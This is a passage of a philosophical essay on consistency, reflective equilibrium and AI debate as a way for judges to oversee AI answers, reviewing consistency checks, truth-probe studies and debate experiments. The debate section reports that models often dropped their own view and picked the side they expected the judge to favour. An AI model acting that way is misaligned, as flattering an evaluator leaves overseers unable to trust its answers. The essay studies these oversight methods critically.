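2. It is worth doing only because he has chosen it, so he must regard his own choices as a source of value.
3. He must therefore value himself as a being who can choose.
4. His victims are also beings who can choose.
5. So he must value them too.

Caligula can accept line 4 and reject line 2. He may say that he simply wants people to suffer and has no theory about what makes things worth doing. Or he can accept Korsgaard's argument up to line 4 and then say that he values his own ability to choose because it is his. Korsgaard's answer to this is that reasons are public, much as the meanings of words are, so nobody can have reasons that count for them alone. If she is right, Caligula contradicts himself, but the judge would have to settle a difficult question about the nature of reasons to see it. If she is wrong, Alice has to add the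 premise that other people's ability to choose matters as much as Caligula's own, which he has never accepted.

Street accepts that a coherent Caligula would have most reason to torture people, and she offers two points that make this easier to believe. First, people who hear about Caligula tend to picture a human being with friends, fears and some capacity for pity, whose cruelty would conflict with much else that he values. A creature that cared about nothing except suffering would be much less like a human. Second, even if Caligula has reason to torture people, everyone else has excellent reason to stop him.

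Both thoughts are sensible, but neither helps Alice refute him. The first is also less reassuring when the debater is an AI system, because an AI system need not share human psychology and only has to state Caligula's commitments in a debate, not live by them.

Realists and Street disagree about what the judge should conclude. A realist thinks Caligula is mistaken, and that Street's theory must be wrong because it implies he isn't. Street thinks the judge can justifiably condemn him and lock him up, but shouldn't say he has misunderstood his own reasons. A judge who accepts Gibbard's expressivism can sincerely call him mistaken. None of these verdicts is based on anything Caligula conceded under questioning.

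### Four ways to protect an answer

Bob can stay consistent without such an extreme personality. He can protect an ordinary answer about meat in four ways, but each may lose him support from the judge.

Bob can *bite the bullet*, accepting an unwelcome consequence of his principle in order to stay consistent. Suppose he holds that only members of our own species have moral claims on us, and Alice points out that this would permit burning dogs for fun. If Bob agrees, he removes the contradiction but commits himself to a claim the judge finds very hard to believe. A principle can't be more probable than its consequences, so if the judge gives a 1% probability to the claim that burning dogs for fun is fine, the principle can have a probability of at most 1%. Bob's answer about bacon may be more probable than his principle, because it could be true for some other reason.

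The penalty a debater faces for biting the bullet, or accepting a conclusion that seems wrong in order to stay consistent, depends on the judge's moral beliefs, which can be mistaken. Around 1785 Jeremy Bentham wrote an essay arguing that the law should not punish sex between men, then a capital crime in England. Most of his contemporaries would have considered this a monstrous consequence of his principles, and he never published the essay. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats biting the bullet as an ordinary part of moral philosophy, and a judge who always penalized it would penalize moral reformers as well as fanatics.

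Bob can avoid unwelcome consequences by adding exceptions to his principle, but he then has to defend each exception. If he says that causing suffering for a trivial benefit is wrong "unless the animal was raised for food", Alice can ask about a farm that raises dogs for food. If he accepts that, she can ask about a farm that raises human babies for food. Bob will then want another exception for humans, and if he justifies it by saying that babies will grow up to be intelligent, she can ask about babies with a fatal illness. The judge may also lose patience with a principle that keeps gaining exceptions. A truthful debater with a complicated view runs the same risk, as Alice did when she defended some kinds of lying.

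A debater can also stay consistent by saying very little. Bob may claim that buying factory-farmed meat isn't wrong and add that he has no opinion about dogs, suffering or what makes anything wrong. His one claim doesn't contradict itself, and Alice has no others to compare it with. But Bob has also given the judge no reason to believe it. If the judge started out 30% confident in his answer, Bob has done nothing to raise that figure, and any good argument from Alice will lower it. Saying little therefore works best when the judge already agrees with Bob, and less well if the rules require both debaters to argue for their answers.

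Finally, Bob can choose one simple principle and apply it to every case. *Coherence and Models for Moral Theorizing* (2014) gives utilitarianism as an especially clear example of a coherent theory, because its single instruction to maximise the good resolves every conflict within it. But the paper treats coherence as a matter of how a theory is built, and points out that a coherent theory may not produce "even a single intuitively attractive moral evaluation". Caligula's theory is as coherent as a utilitarian's, since it is also an instruction to maximise something. A simple principle applies to so many cases that Alice can keep asking about new ones until she finds a consequence that the judge can't accept. Bob then has to accept that consequence himself or add an exception to his principle.

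A more radical version would be to pick any principle and change every other commitment to match it. *Is there a defensible conception of reflective equilibrium?* (Beisbart and Brun, 2024) rules this out on the ground that the person may have changed the subject. Somebody who denies that promises have any force, for example, hardly has a theory of promises. This would be a fair objection to a Caligula who said that "good" means "painful", because he would no longer be disagreeing with the judge about what is good. It is weaker against Bob, because "Nothing we do to animals is wrong" is a terrible answer to Alice's question but still an answer to it.

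### Credence and credibility

A coherent position may not be more likely to be true just because its parts support each other. Richard Brandt complained in 1979 that nobody had explained why the credences people start with should match the *credibility* of what they believe, meaning how much reason there is to believe it. If they don't match, adjusting beliefs to fit each other may produce what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls a "coherent fiction".

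A small calculation with invented numbers makes the objection clearer. Suppose that a principle is as likely to be true as false, and that the judge tests it against a number of judgments about particular cases. Each judgment has a probability *r* of pointing the right way, independently of the others. If *n* judgments all support the principle, the probability that it is true is

*r*ⁿ / (*r*ⁿ + (1 − *r*)ⁿ)

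| Chance that each judgment points the right way | After 1 supporting judgment | After 3 | After 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 60% | 77% | 98% |
| 0.51 | 51% | 53% | 60% |
| 0.50 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.40 | 40% | 23% | 2% |

If each judgment is somewhat reliable, a principle that agrees with them is much more likely to be true. Agreement makes no difference if the judgments are no better than guesses, and if a shared prejudice makes them worse than guesses, the principle becomes less likely the better it fits them. The calculation also assumes that the judgments are independent, which moral judgments from a single upbringing are not. And if Bob picked his commitments because they fit together, the judge can conclude from their agreement only that he picked carefully.

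Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath pressed a similar objection in "Is Reflective Equilibrium Enough?" (2010). They imagined somebody whose considered judgment is that people are morally required to kill at random now and then. This person may meet all of Rawls's conditions, and may reach reflective equilibrium by finding principles that match the judgment. But it would be odd to say that they had become justified in believing that such killing is required. One could insist that people start only from judgments they are justified in holding, but then much of the justification that defenders of the method had credited to the equilibrium would come from the starting judgments.

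Defenders of reflective equilibrium answer that justification doesn't guarantee truth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares the believer in random killing to a scientist who follows scientific procedure but reaches unreasonable conclusions because of an immovable commitment to creationism. Beisbart and Brun add that some starting points may lead to no equilibrium, and that background theories can expose bad judgments. For example, many people are tempted by the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a coin which has landed heads five times is due to land tails. They may accept a rule that fits this belief, but anyone who accepts probability theory has a reason to give the belief up.

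Bob's view of meat could fail in a similar way if it depended on a false theory of what pigs can feel. The judge can test or look up probability theory and biology, but has no comparable theory for deciding whether an animal's pain matters morally. A creationist's colleagues can show him fossils, but Alice has no similar evidence to show the believer in random killing.

### Judgments with weight of their own

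Many defenders of reflective equilibrium concede that coherence can't create credibility from nothing. According to Beisbart and Brun, Nelson Goodman and Israel Scheffler already held in the early 1950s that coherence can only increase credibility that some claims have independently. Catherine Elgin has developed this idea, and Baumberger and Brun require that enough of the commitments in an equilibrium have independent credibility. The commitments that have it are anchor judgments. They don't have to be certain, and their independent credibility isn't enough by itself to justify them. In terms of the table, their *r* is above 0.5.

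This answers Brandt if people can tell which judgments have independent credibility. Beisbart and Brun think it plausible that a normal person's sense of what is credible is reasonably accurate, and they point out that everyone except a sceptic has to assume something similar. They leave the question of which moral judgments qualify to more specialised theories.

Alice has to choose a specific judgment. Against Caligula, she would probably choose the judgment that it is wrong to torture people for fun, which Gibbard gives as an example of a moral truth so clear that there seems no point in stating it. Call this judgment A, and call Caligula's commitments C. The judge can verify that C is consistent, and that C is inconsistent with A. But the judge can infer that C contains a mistake only by accepting A. Since Caligula rejects A, it is a moral bridge premise and not one of his commitments.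 Alice therefore has to establish a moral claim that her opponent denies, as she did in the debate about the promise to a dead man.

This hardly matters for Caligula, because every likely judge accepts A. But people seldom need to debate whether torture for fun is wrong. In the debates they do need, the obvious anchor judgments are either already accepted by both sides or in dispute. Bob can say his most secure moral judgment is that eating a bacon sandwich is fine. Alice may reply that cruelty to pigs is more obviously wrong than bacon is obviously fine, and the judge will have to decide whose judgment has more weight.

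She could try to discredit Bob's judgment without making a moral claim, by explaining where it came from. Peter Singer argued this way about trolley cases, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. He suggested that people object to pushing a man off a bridge, but not to diverting a trolley, because our ancestors evolved emotional reactions to killing at close quarters and never encountered trolleys. That is a claim about human history, and evidence could support or undermine it. But Singer then added that it has no moral importance whether a killing was done by a method that was available a million years ago. That is a moral judgment, although a very easy one to accept.

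The judge's anchor judgments raise the same difficulty. Gibbard discusses the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, who argues that people mostly jump to moral conclusions through emotional intuition and then construct reasons for them, as a lawyer would. If Haidt is right, a judge may feel certain about an anchor judgment for reasons that have little to do with its truth. Gibbard asks why anybody should trust such intuitions, and his question applies to both Alice's and Bob's.

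### Confabulation and convergence

Elgin has another reply, which doesn't require the judge to choose an anchor. She says philosophers underestimate how hard it is to *confabulate*, or make up a false but coherent account. *Understanding* (Bloomfield, 2026), a paper about safety cases in engineering, quotes her view that confabulators succeed only by "sacrificing coherence between first- and second-order beliefs". First-order beliefs are about the subject, and second-order beliefs are about how good the grounds for the first-order ones are. A man who invents a story about where he was last night can make its details agree, but he also believes that inventing details doesn't show what happened, so he has to keep that belief out of the account.

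Alice can therefore ask Bob how he came to believe that species is what matters, what would change his mind, and whether he would have said the same if the organisers had given him the other side. Enough questions like these would probably expose an invented factual story, but a moral principle might survive them. Bob can say that he thought about it carefully and found it self-evident, and Alice would have to say much the same about her belief that animal suffering matters. The fanatic can say it too. Bloomfield warns that conspiracy theories and other fictions can be consistent and convincing, so an account also needs to be tethered to reality. In engineering, test results and accident records can do this. In ethics the nearest equivalents are verdicts about particular cases, which are the anchor judgments discussed earlier.

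Michael Smith was more ambitious in *The Moral Problem* (1994), where he expected that fully rational people would end up wanting the same things. His analysis of reasons depends on this, because he takes the claim that people have a reason to do something in certain circumstances to mean that they would all want it done in those circumstances if they were fully rational. He was encouraged by the moral agreement people have already reached, for example about slavery. If Smith is right, a coherent Caligula is not fully rational, because fully rational people would not end up with his aims.

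But Caligula has no false beliefs, and his desires fit together perfectly. If full rationality requires only knowledge and coherence, he seems to have it, which makes him a counterexample to the claim that fully rational people would agree. If it requires something more, such as concern for other people, Smith's opponent will ask why that belongs to rationality rather than to morality. Freivogel's simulations were far simpler than anything Smith had in mind, but their reasoners usually ended up in different equilibria, so the results give no reason to expect that coherence alone will lead people to agree. And if fully rational people would not agree, Smith's analysis implies that there are no reasons of the kind he describes. Caligula and Alice would then both be mistaken, he in thinking that he had a reason to torture people and she in thinking that he had a reason not to.

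Smith also discussed a successful criminal who believes that he has reason to get rich, however much it harms others. Smith accused him of intellectual arrogance for keeping this opinion when almost everyone disagrees. Alice could make the same complaint about Bob, and the judge could use a survey to check whether most people disagree with him. But to conclude that Bob is mistaken, she also needs the premise that most people are probably right about the question. That is easier to believe about theft than about eating meat, where most people agree with Bob. In 1785, most people would have disagreed with Bentham's view that sex between men should be legal.

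## Evidence from AI systems on consistency, accuracy and moral debate

An AI system can be consistent and still be wrong about a moral question. But its consistency could be evidence that it is right, if AI systems that answer consistently also tend to answer correctly. Researchers can't test this directly on disputed moral questions, because there are no agreed answers. They have tested it on chess positions, forecasts and general knowledge instead.

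### Finding mistakes in a chess engine

The chess engine Leela Chess Zero plays far better than any person, so people can't reliably tell when it has misjudged a position. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) instead checked whether it rated equivalent positions the same. For example, if a position has no pawns and neither side can castle, rotating the board doesn't change who is winning. If Leela rates the rotated position differently, at least one of the two ratings is wrong, although the check can't show which.

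Leela's ratings of chess positions run from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. Fluri and colleagues generated 200,000 positions without pawns and compared the ratings across rotations and reflections of each. The ratings differed by more than 0.05 in 20.2% of the positions, but by more than 0.5 in only 0.09%. The researchers also checked whether a rating stayed about the same after Leela's recommended move, as it should if the move is the best one. In one position from a master-level game, Leela estimated Black's chance of winning at 68% and recommended a rook move, but its estimate fell to zero after that move.

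A program that kept altering positions to make the ratings disagree found up to nine times as many failures as random sampling, which suggests that Alice will do better by choosing her questions than by asking at random. Failures also became rarer as the engine got stronger, falling by a factor of 3 to 6.6 when Leela searched eight times as far before answering.

These checks can show that Leela is wrong somewhere, but passing them is weak evidence that it is right, because a useless engine that rated every position as a draw would pass them all.

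Fluri and colleagues also asked GPT-3.5-turbo, an early OpenAI model, to make bail decisions. Adding crimes to a suspect's record sometimes made the model more likely to grant bail. Unlike the chess checks, this test relies on a moral premise to identify mistakes. The premise is that a longer criminal record shouldn't count in a suspect's favour, which hardly anyone would reject.

### Consistency and accuracy in forecasting

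Forecasts make a better test because researchers can wait to see which ones come true. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) took questions about events in mid-2024 from forecasting sites and news articles. They used these to generate logically related questions, which they put to eight language models, with and without step-by-step reasoning.

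They used ten checks. The simplest tests whether the probabilities of an event and its negation add up to 1. Another tests whether the probability of P, multiplied by the probability of Q if P happens, equals the probability that both happen.

To measure how badly a forecaster fails, the researchers asked how much money a trader could be sure of winning from it. Suppose a forecaster gives each of two parties a 60% chance of winning the same election. A trader could sell it a bet on each party for 60 cents, where each bet pays a dollar if that party wins. The trader collects $1.20 and pays out at most $1. The researchers' version uses a market whose prices move as people trade. If *a* is the forecast for an event and *b* the forecast for its negation, the guaranteed profit is

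−2 log(√(*a*(1 − *b*)) + √((1 − *a*)*b*))

This counts errors near certainty more heavily. Forecasts of 0.5 and 0.6 give a profit of about 0.01, while forecasts of 0.89 and 0.01 give about 0.057, although both pairs miss the correct total of 1 by 0.1.

The researchers compared these results with each forecaster's Brier score, the average squared difference between its forecasts and the actual outcomes. More consistent forecasters were generally more accurate. For some checks, including those on conditional probabilities, the correlation was above 0.9, but others gave little indication of accuracy.

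A forecaster that answers 50% to every question passes seven of the ten checks perfectly, including the one on negation, so some checks might be less informative than others. It fails the check on P and Q because 0.5 × 0.5 is not 0.5. Anyone designing questions for Bob should likewise prefer ones he can't pass by giving the same noncommittal answer every time.

The correlation is less useful to a judge than it looks, because it was found by comparing different forecasters. In a debate, the two sides may be copies of one model arguing for opposite answers to the same question. The judge can't work out which copy is right from the fact that more consistent models tend to be more accurate.

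Paleka and colleagues built a system that asked a model related questions and adjusted its forecasts to remove the trader's profit. The system became more consistent on the checks it had been adjusting for, but not on others, and its forecasts were no more accurate. The original correlation between consistency and accuracy probably arose because better models are both more consistent and more accurate. Training debaters to be consistent may therefore not make them more accurate.

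### Searching for truth through consistency

In 2022, Burns and colleagues proposed using consistency to find the knowledge stored in a language model. They trained a small program, called a probe, to read the model's internal activity and assign each statement a probability of being true. Without showing it the correct answers, they trained the probe to give a statement and its negation probabilities that add up to 1, with one close to 1 and the other close to 0. They hoped that the feature fitting this pattern would be truth.

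Farquhar and colleagues proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) that arbitrary features can satisfy an objective that rewards a probe for being confident and consistent just as well as truth does. For example, a probe could assign 1 to the answer "yes" and 0 to the answer "no" for every question that begins with a vowel, and do the reverse for every other question. It would be perfectly confident and consistent without tracking truth. Any other way of sorting the questions into two groups would also work, including by what a vegetarian would say or by what Bob would say.

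*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025), by Wen and colleagues, adds the stronger requirement that answers be *mutually predictable*, meaning that the model can easily predict each answer after seeing the others. Their method searches for a set of answers that fits this requirement, and a consistency rule excludes trivial solutions, such as marking everything true. On some tests with known answers, training a model on these answers worked about as well as training it on the correct ones.

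This is encouraging for subjects the model already understands, but the method can find only concepts that are already prominent in the model. A model trained on a lot of mathematics may predict correct solutions from one another more easily than incorrect ones. A widely shared moral prejudice could also make answers predictable from one another. The method would then recover the prejudice, with no answer key to reveal the mistake.

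### How consistent models' moral answers are

In *SaGE*, Bonagiri, Vennam and colleagues (2024) made an early measurement of consistency. They generated five paraphrases of each of 10,000 moral questions and put them to eleven language models. For every answer they generated a "rule of thumb", a short principle that the answer seemed to follow. They then scored each model by how similar in meaning its rules were across paraphrases of the same question.

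The best score was 0.681, with higher scores meaning more consistent answers. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored higher than the more capable GPT-4. The researchers also tested two other sets of questions, which did have correct answers, and concluded that consistency and accuracy were not directly related. This study compared a model's answers to paraphrases of the same question, and a model can give the same wrong answer to every paraphrase. Most of the forecasting checks compare answers to different questions, which may be why the two studies' results seem to conflict.

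A low score also doesn't establish a contradiction. If a model cites keeping promises in one answer and helping people in need in another, the two rules differ in meaning, but a person can consistently hold both. The score is better at detecting changes in a model's reasons than contradictions between them.

*Evaluating Moral Beliefs across LLMs through a Pluralistic Framework* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) tested four models in Chinese, asking whether acts such as loud shouting were moral and then whether *not* doing them was moral. The models' paired verdicts were consistent between 53% and 84% of the time. Their verdicts on an act matched their choices in a story about it between 42% and 77% of the time.

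The second comparison doesn't necessarily reveal mistakes. Shouting can be generally wrong and still be the right choice in a story where somebody is about to step in front of a bus. Changing the gender of the people in the stories is a fairer test, because gender rarely affects the right choice. Agreement on that test was between 87% and 96%.

Carro and colleagues used a rewording test to select questions, and all four models, from 2024 and 2025, kept their positions on 145 of 300. If the models were equally consistent and changed position independently of each other, each kept its position on about 83% of the questions. This is a rough estimate, and the real figure could be lower, since models trained on similar text probably change position on the same questions.

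### Contradictions that depend on the translation

In August 2026, Nokhiz and colleagues looked for contradictions in a stricter sense in three small, openly available models, Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-OSS-20B. These are far weaker than the leading models of 2026, so the results are little evidence of how a frontier system would do.

The researchers wrote four scenarios.

- A woman with dementia keeps asking for her dead husband, and her child lies that he is at the shop.
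- The manager of a public library system must choose between busy branches and small ones.
- A hospital director funds care for ten dying children instead of screening that would save fifty adults a year.
- A manager must decide whether to dismiss a remorseful employee who has repeatedly broken the rules.

For each scenario, the researchers wrote three prompts in the style of each of three schools of ethics: deontology (which judges acts by rules and duties), utilitarianism, and virtue ethics (which judges acts by the character they express). The 36 prompts produced 108 answers. Google's Gemini models and human annotators translated the answers into modal logic, which adds symbols for "necessarily", "possibly" and "ought" to ordinary logic. The researchers then compared each model's three answers in pairs.

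The number of conflicting pairs, out of nine in each case, was as follows.

| School of ethics | Dementia | Library | Hospital | Employee | All scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deontology | 7 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 9 of 36 |
| Utilitarianism | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 7 of 36 |
| Virtue ethics | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 of 36 |

The researchers emphasise a contradiction rate of up to 78%, which is the seven out of nine in the first cell. Across the whole study the rate was 19 out of 108, or about 18%. (Two of the averages printed in the paper are higher than its own detailed figures imply.)

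Even this lower rate depends heavily on the translation. The main text works through one conflict for each of the three schools, and each conflict comes from something the translation added.

In the dementia case, the conclusion of one of Llama's answers was that whether the lie was right depended on motives and consequences. In another answer, it depended on weighing honesty against harm and considering the long-term effects. The translators wrote both as "if and only if" statements. The researchers combined these to derive that considering motives and consequences is equivalent to an obligation to do this weighing, and they counted a conflict because the two ideas aren't the same. But the derivation never contains both a claim and its denial. The two answers are consistent as translated, because all eleven formulas are true if every basic statement is true except the one describing the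 lie as a straightforward violation of duty.

In the library case, one answer called giving money to small branches "morally justifiable" and "morally correct". Another said that favouring busy branches could be considered justifiable from a utilitarian perspective. The translators turned the first into an obligation, which ruled out the second. If "morally correct" means only "permissible", both policies may be acceptable. The prompts also supplied different facts, so a consistent utilitarian should answer them differently. In one prompt, funding small branches would do the most good, while in the other, spreading the money evenly would reduce total library use.

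In the employee case, one answer was that dismissal might be the only correct option if the company valued strict rules above all. Another was that the manager should explore alternatives before deciding. These answers are compatible because a manager can consider every alternative and still dismiss the employee. They would conflict only if upholding the policy meant not exploring alternatives first, and Llama's answers contain no such claim.

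Some of the other conflicts may be strict contradictions, but a judge who relied on this method would risk penalising debaters for bridge premises they never accepted. Nokhiz and colleagues list the loss of nuance in translation as a limitation.

### Arguing for and against one's own beliefs

In October 2025, Carro and colleagues had their four models debate the 145 remaining questions. The debaters were OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. A weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, judged the debates. Each debater had three turns of about 200 words, and in one format every pair argued both sides of each question.

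The researchers summarised the wins in Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. All four models had higher ratings when they argued for positions they already held. Carro and colleagues take this as support for the refutation advantage, because they count a model arguing against its own belief as lying.

The judge's own beliefs could explain much of the result. In the format where both sides argued simultaneously, Haiku, the judge, chose the same answer to a given question 84.5% of the time, even though the debaters changed and swapped sides. If Haiku tends to share the four debaters' beliefs, which is likely for models with similar training, then a debater defending its own belief is usually defending the judge's too. Swapping sides controls for differences in the debaters' skill, but not for the judge already agreeing with one side.

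The quality ratings also make it harder to attribute sincere debaters' wins to their sincerity. Another model, GPT-5-chat, compared individual arguments without knowing which ones matched the debater's beliefs. It rated arguments against the debater's beliefs as clearer, more relevant and more likely to attack the opponent. Insincere debaters apparently wrote better arguments, even though they lost more often.

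The experiment also shows that models often drop their own view to win. Before some debates, the researchers described the judge as someone who would disagree with the debater, and let the debater pick a side. The models often chose the side they expected the judge to like. Organisers who let debaters choose a side should therefore probably tell them little about the judge.

None of this isolates the effect of exposing a contradiction. The researchers didn't require debaters to look for contradictions, and their main results don't include how often debaters did. The researchers also removed every question on which a model wavered, which are the questions where an opponent could most easily have exposed an inconsistency.

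Liu and colleagues had earlier used debate to test how firmly models held their moral choices. A model chose an option, another model argued for the rejected one over two rounds, and the first model then reconsidered. ChatGPT and Gemini held firmly to their choices, while the Chinese models Ernie and ChatGLM were more ambiguous. Holding firm could reflect either a well-considered view or a failure to engage with the opposing arguments, and the opponents could use any argument, so this experiment doesn't isolate inconsistency either.

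### A system with inconsistency on its list of attacks

*Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains* (Giovannelli and Kent, 2026) describes a system called CHAL that comes closer to Alice's way of arguing. Each debater keeps a written record of its thesis, definitions, assumptions, evidence and claims, much like a commitment store, and gives most entries a strength between 0 and 1. The opponent attacks specific entries. A separate adjudicator model decides whether each attack succeeds, and the debaters must then weaken the entries they failed to defend.

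CHAL also discourages debaters from staying consistent by saying very little. By default, it calculates the strength of a thesis by multiplying the average strength of its supporting claims by *n*/(*n* + 1), where *n* is the number of claims. A thesis with one claim of strength 1 gets 0.5, while one with four claims of strength 0.8 gets 0.64.

Debaters choose their attacks from a list of 27. One is to show that the opponent's claims contradict each other, and another is to expose an unacknowledged conflict between the opponent's values. Both belong to a group of eleven "undercutting" attacks, which also includes pointing out circular reasoning and overgeneralisation. In the main experiment, each side made about 25 attacks per debate, of which eight or nine were undercutting. Giovannelli and Kent report totals only for the broad groups, not how often debaters alleged a contradiction or how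 often doing so worked.

In one debate about free will, a debater playing an empiricist had recorded the principle that a statement about the physical world has meaning only if people can test it. Its opponent, playing a believer in the supernatural, objected that nobody can test the principle itself, so it is meaningless by its own standard. The empiricist answered that the principle was a rule about language, not a claim about the world. The adjudicator upheld the objection.

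Giovannelli and Kent present this as a sign that the adjudicator holds both sides to the same standard. But when the adjudicator translated the principle into logic, it left out the words "about the physical world" and applied the principle to every statement. A rule about which statements have meaning is arguably not about the physical world, and in that case the principle doesn't apply to itself. The adjudicator criticised the empiricist for relying on a restriction that the principle lacked, but the principle did contain one. Alice could win a debate against Bob through the same kind of mistake.

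The experiment's main result is about the adjudicator's values. The two sides debated free will ten times under each of three scoring rules, with the same starting beliefs.

| What the adjudicator scored | Empiricist did best | Supernaturalist did best | Attacks upheld | Attacks unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 8 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 59% | 8% |
| Logic and ethics equally | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 64% | 12% |
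| Ethics | 2 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 14% | 73% |

(The last row adds up to eleven, presumably because of a tie.) The ethical standard was a form of deontology, which favoured the supernaturalist's argument that moral responsibility requires free will. The debaters made broadly the same arguments each time, but the winner changed with the adjudicator's standard. Most attacks went unresolved under the ethical standard because they raised no ethical issue. This is only a demonstration, because free will isn't a first-order moral question and one model, OpenAI's o4-mini, played every role. But it illustrates how far a judge's values can decide a debate, even when the judge examines every attack separately.

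### Debates with answers on record

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, the experiment on judges with strong prior views, used 121 claims about COVID-19 that experts had checked against scientific papers. The 68 judges could question AI advisers that cited sources. Debate raised their accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%. After consultancy, in which the adviser was wrong half the time, accuracy fell slightly, from 61.4% to 60.0%.

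Debate raised accuracy by around seven percentage points for both mainstream and sceptical judges. Its advantage over consultancy was much larger for mainstream judges, mostly because consultancy made them less accurate but made sceptics more accurate. Mainstream judges gave up a correct answer in 22.9% of consultancy sessions, compared with 8.6% of debates. So hearing from an opponent seems to make people less likely to be talked out of a correct belief.

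In these debates, an opponent could cite a paper showing that a claim about masks was false, but Alice can't disprove a moral premise that way. The improvement could have come from such evidence, from hearing both sides, or from seeing contradictions exposed.

### What these studies have not measured

To find out what exposing a contradiction adds, researchers could run the same debates with and without a rule against pointing out conflicts among an opponent's commitments, allowing all other arguments in both cases. None of these studies made this comparison, nor did the earlier experiments on handwritten digits and on how people revise their moral principles.

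The studies also don't show how often debaters defending false answers contradict themselves on moral questions, or whether truthful debaters do so less often. The argument that consistency favours the truth depends on that difference. The studies don't report how often judges accept a false accusation of inconsistency either, although the exchange about testable statements suggests that it happens.

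Some of this would be easy to find out. CHAL requires debaters to label every attack, so a researcher could use its transcripts to count how many alleged contradictions the adjudicator upheld. A logician could then check which of them were strict. This would measure how often accusations of contradiction succeed and how often they are sound, but not whether they help the right side win.

Measuring accuracy would require questions with known answers that the judge can't look up, and the result might not carry over to ethics. The experiment would also have to be large. If judges were right 70% of the time without accusations of inconsistency and 75% of the time with them, researchers would need about 1,250 debates under each set of rules to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance. The COVID-19 study had 448 debates in total. Its judges took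 eleven minutes per debate on average, and at that pace 2,500 debates would take about 460 hours to judge.
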